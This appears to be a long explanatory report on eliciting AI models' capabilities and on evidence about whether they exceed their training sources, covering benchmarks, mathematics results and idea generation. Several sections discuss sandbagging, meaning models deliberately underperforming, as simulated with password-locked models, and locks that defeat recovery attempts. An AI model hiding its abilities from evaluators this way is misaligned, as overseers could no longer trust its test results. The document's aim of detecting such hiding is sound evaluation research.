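To tell whether training has added an ability, researchers need to know what the model could do before. An ordinary test can badly underestimate this if it involves too little elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, more attempts or further training to draw out a model's best performance. Careless elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is.

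### Successes and failures as evidence

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, provided that it wasn't luck and the model had no outside help. For example, a model that translates a difficult French letter well can translate French. A bad translation may mean that the model lacks the ability, but the prompt may also have been confusing, or the software may have cut the answer short. To prove that the model can't translate French, an evaluator would have to try every possible prompt and set-up.

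*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to give such answers, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating single French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

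Evaluators can measure only what a model exhibits in the set-ups they try, so

highest score among the set-ups tried ≤ highest score among all permitted set-ups

The right-hand side is the model's true peak. Apart from chance and scoring errors, more elicitation work can only bring the measured value closer to it. The difference between the two can be large. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

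### From instructions to fine-tuning

The easiest method is to improve the instructions. Better instructions can reveal an ability that the model wasn't using because it misread the task or answered too hastily. But instructions that contain part of the solution, such as the name of the theorem that a proof needs, start to add ability. The effects of a prompt are also hard to predict. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, on several models. Even apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores, and different models responded to different prompts, so an evaluator can't find the best prompt for one model by testing another.

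Worked examples in the prompt show the model the expected format and standard. But if they closely resemble the test questions, the model can copy the method from the examples, and the score then measures how well it follows a pattern.

A larger reasoning budget lets the model write more before it answers. This can reveal abilities that depend on intermediate steps, as in the two-hop experiment, where the model did much better when it wrote out the missing link. Extra reasoning doesn't add ability the way a dictionary does, because it provides no outside information. But it narrows what the result shows, since a model that needs a million tokens to solve a problem can't necessarily solve it with a thousand.

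Tools are harder to classify. A command line lets a model run and correct its own programs, which mostly reveals its skill as a programmer. But a web search may simply return the answer, and a weak chess model that can consult Stockfish will play like Stockfish. The harness can make an equally large difference, because it also controls what the model remembers between steps.

Giving a model repeated attempts at a problem reveals abilities that appear only occasionally, but the method of choosing among the attempts can supply an ability the model lacks. If the evaluator picks the right attempt with an answer key, the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on problems whose answers nobody knows.

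Fine-tuning is usually the most demanding method, since it requires good examples and access to the model's weights. It can reveal abilities that no known prompt brings out, but it is also the most likely to teach the model something new. Taylor and colleagues found a clear example of this in noughts and crosses. After fine-tuning on a single winning game, most of their models won nearly every time, because the computer opponent always gave the same replies and the models could repeat the winning moves. An opponent that varied its play would have revealed that the models were repeating moves from that game.

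In other cases, the small number of examples is evidence of what the model had learned before. One worked solution can't contain the mathematics needed for thousands of different problems. If accuracy on all of them jumps after training on that one solution, the model must already have learned most of the mathematics.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators normally can't check whether they have found everything a model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. They measured each model's full ability with the password, then tried to recover that ability without the password. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate the poor code of Pythia-1B unless it saw the password.

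Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer is less informative and easier to memorise. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on examples of one usually unlocked the other. This is strong evidence that the training revealed ability the model already had, since programming examples don't teach a model to solve equations.

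The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an early and fairly weak Meta model, did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on an earlier Claude's answers, and that their result weakens the conclusions from such tests. The same problem arises whenever a model may be better than any person at a task, because nobody can then write examples as good as its best work.

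Evaluators who can grade answers but not write good ones can use reinforcement learning. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 solutions, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward.

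Later studies disagree about how reliable fine-tuning is. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested 11 password-locked models on school science questions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested two locked models made by Mistral. The table gives the share of hidden performance recovered in the first study and accuracy in the second, so its two columns are not directly comparable.

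| Method | Le and colleagues, share recovered | Niyigaba and colleagues, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 90–103% | 28% and 18% |
| Targeted changes to internal activations | 94–101% | 52% and 52% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | – | 58% and 51% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 0–3% | 16% and 16% |

In the second study, putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning on a small number of examples. Fine-tuning results also varied by about 17 percentage points between runs for the first model. The two studies used different locks and training settings, so it's unclear which difference matters most. Like a failed prompt, a failed fine-tuning run may reflect the method rather than the model's ability. Evaluators who tried only fine-tuning, the most expensive method, on the Mistral models would have missed much of their ability.

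The method of Le and colleagues also shows how simple some of these locks are. They recorded a model's internal activations with and without the password and found the direction v along which the two differ. They then replaced the activations h with

h − (h·v)v + t\*v

where t\* is the position along v that the model normally has when it sees the password. In one small model, that position was +68 with the password and −28 without it. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the activations about 60% of the way, and then rose sharply. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction. But the recordings require the password or some other way to make the model perform well, which an outside evaluator would usually lack. A version that did without the password recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance on a test of hazardous knowledge.

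Every method in that study failed against a stronger kind of lock, which scrambles the model's internal activations whenever the password is missing. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance, even though the model with the password was within four percentage points of its original accuracy. An evaluator without the password could easily have concluded that the ability was gone.

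Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to find than password-locked ones. A password lock is a simple rule, and they had directly trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, which probably made it easier to bring back. In a small artificial task, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock.

Models may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. Researchers usually simulate this with password-locked models. When Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned two such models on one correct example per task, the models recovered all of their hidden performance. But on a set of computer-security challenges, one model gained about 35 points, while the password raised its score by only 13. Models without a password lock also gained up to 10 points on some other tests. The scores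 don't show whether the training taught the models something new or the password left some of their ability unused. Giving the same training to a model known to lack the ability would be a useful control, because any improvement would have to be newly learned.

### How METR and AISI carry out elicitation

METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether AI agents could pose risks by acting autonomously. The protocol was meant to avoid being overly conservative about what a model might do. The accompanying guide explains how to run a model on the tasks, calculate an overall score, allow for abilities that the test failed to bring out, and check that the results are meaningful.

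Evaluators also have to decide which failures are spurious, meaning caused by the test rather than the model. If an agent fails because a web page didn't load, an evaluator might repair the connection and run the task again. But a more capable agent might have found the information elsewhere. METR warns that evaluators who wrongly dismiss failures as spurious will overestimate the model.

AISI's protocol is a checklist for the whole experiment. Researchers first establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They then find and fix gross failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report their results, including negative ones, in a common format.

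AISI also considers who would be eliciting the performance. An amateur may be able to write a better prompt but not build a system in which several copies of a model criticise each other's work. The relevant peak for a given threat is therefore the best performance that the people posing it could obtain, which may be well below what AISI's own specialists can achieve.

To understand a model's score, evaluators need a record of what the model did. AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, keeps detailed logs of each run. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), by AISI's Science of Evaluation team, describes early results from analysing the thousands of transcripts that AISI's tests produce. Transcripts can expose scores that are too low because a command was missing, or too high because the agent found the answer in a file.

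### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that develops tests of general intelligence. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so taking more actions to solve a game earns a lower score.

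In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on games that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at every level of reasoning effort, shown here with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
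| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from it.

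OpenAI had already argued that this was important. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined the poor results of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and used compaction, which condenses older messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

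The harness also changed how much reasoning appeared to help. With the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points, and low effort scored lower than no reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within about three points of each other. An evaluator who had tried only the Standard harness might have concluded that Astra needs a large reasoning budget for these games, when it mainly needed to keep the reasoning it had already done.

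ARC Prize prefers the Standard figure for comparing companies' models because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter figure of 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's peak because it measures how well Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. The adapter gives Astra no information about the games, so by the dictionary test it reveals Astra's ability rather than adding to it.

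Much of the press coverage compared scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely repeated comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The outlet acknowledged making this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

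ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving guards. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and does not treat them as comparable with its human test results because the participants could not run code.

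### How a measured peak can be too high

A measured peak can also be higher than the true one. The most familiar reason is that test questions, or their answers, have leaked into the model's training data. If a share L of the questions has leaked and the model always gets those right, a model with a true accuracy of a will score

L + (1 − L)a

If a fifth of the test questions have leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, a true accuracy of 50% is measured as 60%. Evaluators can guard against leaks by writing new questions after the model is trained or by keeping the questions private, as ARC Prize does. The questions can't be fully private if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send them there. Leaks can also happen during elicitation, when a worked example or fine-tuning example duplicates a test question, so AISI's protocol requires researchers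 to keep these examples separate from the test questions.

Another error is to use the test itself to choose the best set-up. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, whatever the prompt. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts, the best one will score about 59% on average, just by chance. Taylor and colleagues ran this risk when they fine-tuned a model for many rounds and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation. This may explain part of the overshoot. Evaluators can avoid the error by choosing the set-up on separate questions and then running it once on the test. Niyigaba and colleagues did this by setting aside 400 MMLU questions for tuning every method. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's six scores average 98.3%, so the choice of reasoning effort hardly matters.

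The scoring method can also inflate the result. Le and colleagues tested their activation edit on a published model with the stronger kind of lock. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but 35% when they also required coherent text. Evaluators should therefore score the kind of output a user would need.

Hints from people are harder to measure. An expert who suggests a method has clearly contributed to the solution, but even a neutral reaction can help. On a question with four options, a random guesser is right 25% of the time. If a person asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, and the guesser then picks another option, the success rate rises to 50%. To prevent this, evaluators can fix in advance what people may say and when, and publish every message. If the work needs a person's guidance, they can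 report a joint result and compare it with what the same person achieves without the model.

Finally, someone may publish a success without mentioning the failures. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The success shows that the model can solve the problem, but readers who see only that attempt will greatly overestimate how often it does. Evaluators can avoid this by setting the number of attempts beforehand and reporting all of them, including those made with prompts and harnesses they later abandoned. Automatic logs make the report easier to check if the evaluator releases them for every run.

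## Results against human baselines and on unsolved problems

Zhang and colleagues could tell when a chess model had surpassed the players in its training data because they knew those players' ratings. Nobody has comparable ratings for the people whose writing trained GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so researchers give a model and a group of people the same tasks, or give the model problems that no one has solved.

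### Test-takers and training sources

The people who take a test rarely wrote the model's training data, so a model can outscore them without exceeding its sources. A student taking a physics exam has three hours and no books, while the author of the textbook the model learned from spent years on it and had colleagues correct mistakes in the early drafts. If the student scores 60, the model scores 90, and the author would score 98 with unlimited time, the model beats the student by 30 points but is still below the author.

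A model can also perform worse than the best humans and still exceed its training data. For example, a great poker player may never have written about the game, so a model could play worse than her but better than everyone whose advice it has read. Human baselines also depend on motivation, because people with nothing to gain from a good score may not try very hard.

Testing models on unsolved problems avoids part of this difficulty. If nobody has published a solution, a model that finds one has done better than its best source on that problem. But it may not have exceeded its sources' combined knowledge, since the solution could follow from results that different people published.

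### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks came from the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models of October 2025 were approaching these experts in the quality of the finished work, and the models did better with more reasoning, more background information and a better harness. Models have improved considerably since then.

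Researchers usually report comparisons with human professionals as a win rate, the share of cases in which an expert judge prefers the model's work without knowing who produced it. A model with a 50% win rate does as well as a randomly chosen professional, which falls far short of beating the best one. If the model's work varies in quality just as the professionals' does, it has only a one in 11 chance of producing the best piece in a contest with ten of them.

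A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning work is. A model could beat a professional on 60 of 100 tasks by writing slightly better reports, but make a ruinous mistake on five of the others. An employer might reasonably prefer the professional.

Each task here belongs to a single occupation, so breadth of knowledge can't explain good results the way it could on an exam that is half cryptography and half law. More likely explanations are that the model makes fewer random slips, gives more weight to the best-informed writers in each field, and was later trained on graded work. Because the judges are people, polished presentation may also account for part of the model's advantage.

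### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They took unusual care to give the human side a fair chance, letting the experts choose their issues, research them beforehand, practise for hours and compete for cash bonuses of £1,000.

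On the most concrete measure, donations, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give to Save the Children. A persuader can't start over with the same listener and keep the best of ten conversations, so the comparison reflects ordinary rather than best-case performance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from presenting more information, faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This suggests that the AI's individual arguments were not much better than a good debater's, but that it could draw on far more of what others had written in the same time. The text format probably helped too, since canvassers normally rely on their voice and often their presence, so it's unclear how the AI would compare with the same canvassers in their usual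 work.

### Mathematics with known answers

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. OpenAI reported a score of 35 out of 42. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the companies tested the models on a computerised approximation of the exam, and the gold medals they claimed were unofficial.

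About one contestant in 12 wins a gold medal, so these scores placed the models among the strongest students but not above them all. The students also had only four and a half hours for each set of three problems. Coaches and mathematicians with no time limit wrote many of the olympiad solutions models can learn from.

In a harder test called First Proof, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but never published, so the models could not have read the solutions. OpenAI submitted answers to the first round after a week in which mathematicians gave its models feedback. For some problems, it used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped set up the project, asked in Scientific American how anyone could "judge how much is human and how much is AI" in such cases.

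For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees assessed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, as Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős*. That total combines the results of all four systems, so each system may have solved fewer by itself.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an early comparison of models, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight (17%) in at least one run, a measure called pass@2. OpenAI now reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, although Epoch AI corrected the problem set in the meantime.

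OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of those 48. This could have inflated its models' scores, but it can't account for Astra's score of 98%. Even if the same share of the current problems had leaked and Astra got all of those right, it would still need to solve about 95% of the rest to reach that score. However, the problems have known solutions, so a perfect score would only show that Astra can match what the problem writers already knew.

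### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. GPT-5 had instead done a useful literature search, finding solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public database of Erdős problems, did not know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that the vice president deleted it.

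Later results were real solutions, but reports of them rarely included how many problems the model had failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how much people had helped. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test that sets these conditions in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, each important enough that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human guidance. They could run code and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

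GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved five problems in all:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
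| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The $405 disproof came from the official run. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software calculated its spending at an older model's lower rates, which allowed it to go over budget. Adamczewski and Bloom left this solution out of the score.

The 3% is close to a pass@1 score under strict conditions. The five solutions measure peak performance, which was much more expensive to obtain. At $300 per attempt, the official run implies about $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra also failed in 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, usually around three per problem. If it can solve a problem a third of the time, it still has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row, so it may be able to solve a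 few more of these problems.

Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores. An OpenAI model had earlier solved another famous Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines proved a known theorem that was missing from Lean's library. But the test also leaves very little room for lucky guesses or cheating, because the checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the original statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

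Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from any source. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI earlier that month. They may enter the training data of future models, so Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

### Navier–Stokes and what the model was given

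The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. They are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always continues to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the speed can become infinite if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force.

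OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. About 10,000 copies worked as agents at the same time and exchanged messages. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. The agents produced around 130 billion tokens on this problem. OpenAI's researchers estimated the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

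OpenAI's staff guided the agents' work. They first assigned the agents to all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this guidance. OpenAI does not report that any person contributed mathematical ideas, but choosing which problem and which partial results to pursue is a substantial part of research.

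It is harder to establish what the model had been given. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had used AI to solve a related fluid problem with an outside force. Buckmaster alleges in Scientific American that OpenAI turned to the version with a force after learning of their work. OpenAI says it gave the versions with and without a force to separate groups of agents.

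The pair had also kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before the pair released it. At first, the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data.

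Even if OpenAI is right about the drafts, the rumour was useful information. It contained no mathematics, but it suggested that problems this difficult were now solvable, which made it reasonable to spend millions of dollars on them. A fair comparison with mathematicians would give them the same hint.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so it claimed progress on about 9% of them. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a tiny amount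 compared with the Navier–Stokes effort.

OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs but did not release the prompts. An independent group of mathematicians advised the company on the release without endorsing the results.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that is a poor estimate of the overall error rate, because experts had had almost no time to read the rest. Papers that rely on each other can also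 fail together, so there are fewer independent pieces of evidence than manuscripts.

### What outsiders have confirmed

OpenAI and others announced three more major results in October and November. One concerns Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the related Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only the first part.

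Another is the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem posed in 1859 about how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The same day, he and Buckmaster posted an AI-assisted paper on the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, with a stronger result than OpenAI's. The table shows how far checking had progressed by late November.

| Result | Computer check | Outside assessment |
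| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Passed in Lean | The Clay institute considers the problem "apparently" settled but has not finished its review |
| Soundness of Yang–Mills theory | Passed in Lean, about 1 million lines | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Passed in Lean, 17 million lines | Lean's developers and the group that supports its mathematics library certified the statement and the proof |
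| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Incomplete, because a data file is missing | None |

A Lean check shows only that the code proves the statement written in it. A person has to confirm that this statement correctly states the original problem and that the accompanying paper describes the same proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not match its Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

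The checks also don't require anyone to understand the argument. The five physicists said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof for Yang–Mills theory, which OpenAI has not published. They instead checked that the Lean code corresponded to the right problem. A correct proof is enough to show that a model can exceed its sources, but mathematicians will have to read the proofs to learn how the model did it.

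### Which mechanisms could explain the solutions

A majority vote among experts can't explain the two Erdős disproofs, because the prevailing guess was wrong in both cases. Problem 1 concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two selections of numbers have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Astra proved that it can be below any given fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

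Problem 74 is about networks that can very nearly be coloured with two colours so that linked points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some of these networks would still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the network is close enough to two-colourable. A model that had only learned the most common opinion would have tried to prove the opposite in both cases.

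Selection can't explain them either, since no source had a solution. Astra also doesn't seem to have recited a hidden solution, because on a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of Problem 74 and three among its four proofs of Problem 126.

Combination is a much better candidate. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas, and that experts may need a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, the AI mainly supplied more skilled labour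 than anyone had previously devoted to the problem.

Feedback during the work probably also helped, since in the Erdős test Astra could run calculations and use Lean to find faults in a proof before revising it. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to use such feedback well, but none of these results shows how much that training contributed.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also involved a person's judgement. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler case he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he wrote, and supplied key steps he could not yet fully explain. This is strong evidence that together they went beyond what either had been given, but weaker evidence about what Claude could have done alone.

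The human baseline is uncertain here too, because another mathematician may have proved the result first. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, Claude helped to prove something that one person had already worked out but that no published source contained.

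The remaining half of the Yang–Mills problem may be a better test of whether a model can do more than combine existing ideas. Witten believes it has no equivalent of Balaban's groundwork for an AI to build on, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

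## Quality and range in writing and idea generation

A proof checker can verify a model's solution to an Erdős problem, but people have to judge stories, product ideas and research proposals, and they often disagree. Critics also complain most about typical output in these fields. Several studies have found that a model's ordinary work can compete with that of skilled people, but evidence about its best work is much weaker.

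### Product ideas

An early study, *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023), compared three sets of ideas for new consumer products. Students on a product design course at an elite university wrote the first set before language models were available. GPT-4 wrote the second from the same prompt and the third from a prompt that also contained some highly rated ideas. A panel of college-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per idea. The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.8% for those GPT-4 wrote without examples and 49.3% for those GPT-4 wrote with examples.

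GPT-4 also produced most of the best 10% of ideas, according to Big Think. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues followed up in 2026 with *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, which studied ideas for products for college students priced under $50. Models' ideas were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top 10%. If models and people contributed equal numbers of ideas, 17.5% of the models' ideas and 2.5% of the people's would rank that high.

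A higher average can produce a gap this large without any special talent for exceptional ideas. If both sets are normally distributed with the same spread, a difference of about one standard deviation between the averages is enough. The top 10% is also a fairly broad category, and a company looking for one outstanding product cares about a much smaller group.

Terwiesch and colleagues ruled out the explanation that models simply write more persuasive pitches. They also found that the models' ideas were less novel than people's. This fits the high purchase ratings, since people may find it easier to imagine buying something familiar. Girotra and colleagues had not examined how similar the ideas were to one another, which matters because 200 variations on one product give a company fewer chances of success than 200 different products.

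### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists have standard tests for the ability to produce varied ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, test-takers list words whose meanings are as different as possible, and a program calculates how far apart those meanings are. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 100,000 people and found that models could beat the human average on this test.

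A model can beat the average of 100,000 people and still score lower than thousands of them. The test also doesn't measure usefulness, so someone who picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews more recent studies, in which models do worse than people on divergent thinking, the gap depends on the task, and the choice of prompt affects originality more than the choice of model.

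### Research ideas before anyone tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran a more demanding comparison. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each for a new prompting technique. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote ideas on the same topics. Another language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers then rated them without knowing their source. The table shows scores from 1 to 10, averaged over each idea's reviewers.

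| Source of the 49 ideas | Novelty: mean | Spread (SD) | Highest | Overall: mean | Spread (SD) | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 4.86 | 1.26 | 7.00 | 4.69 | 1.16 | 6.67 |
| AI, ranked automatically | 5.62 | 1.39 | 8.33 | 4.83 | 1.34 | 7.50 |
| AI, chosen by a researcher | 5.78 | 1.07 | 8.33 | 5.32 | 1.24 | 7.50 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty on average, and the highest-rated ideas also came from the AI. But the AI agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted only a handful, while each researcher wrote one idea within ten days, and 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot. The researchers ranked their submissions, on average, in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the study mostly compared researchers' ordinary ideas with the best a ranking system could find among thousands.

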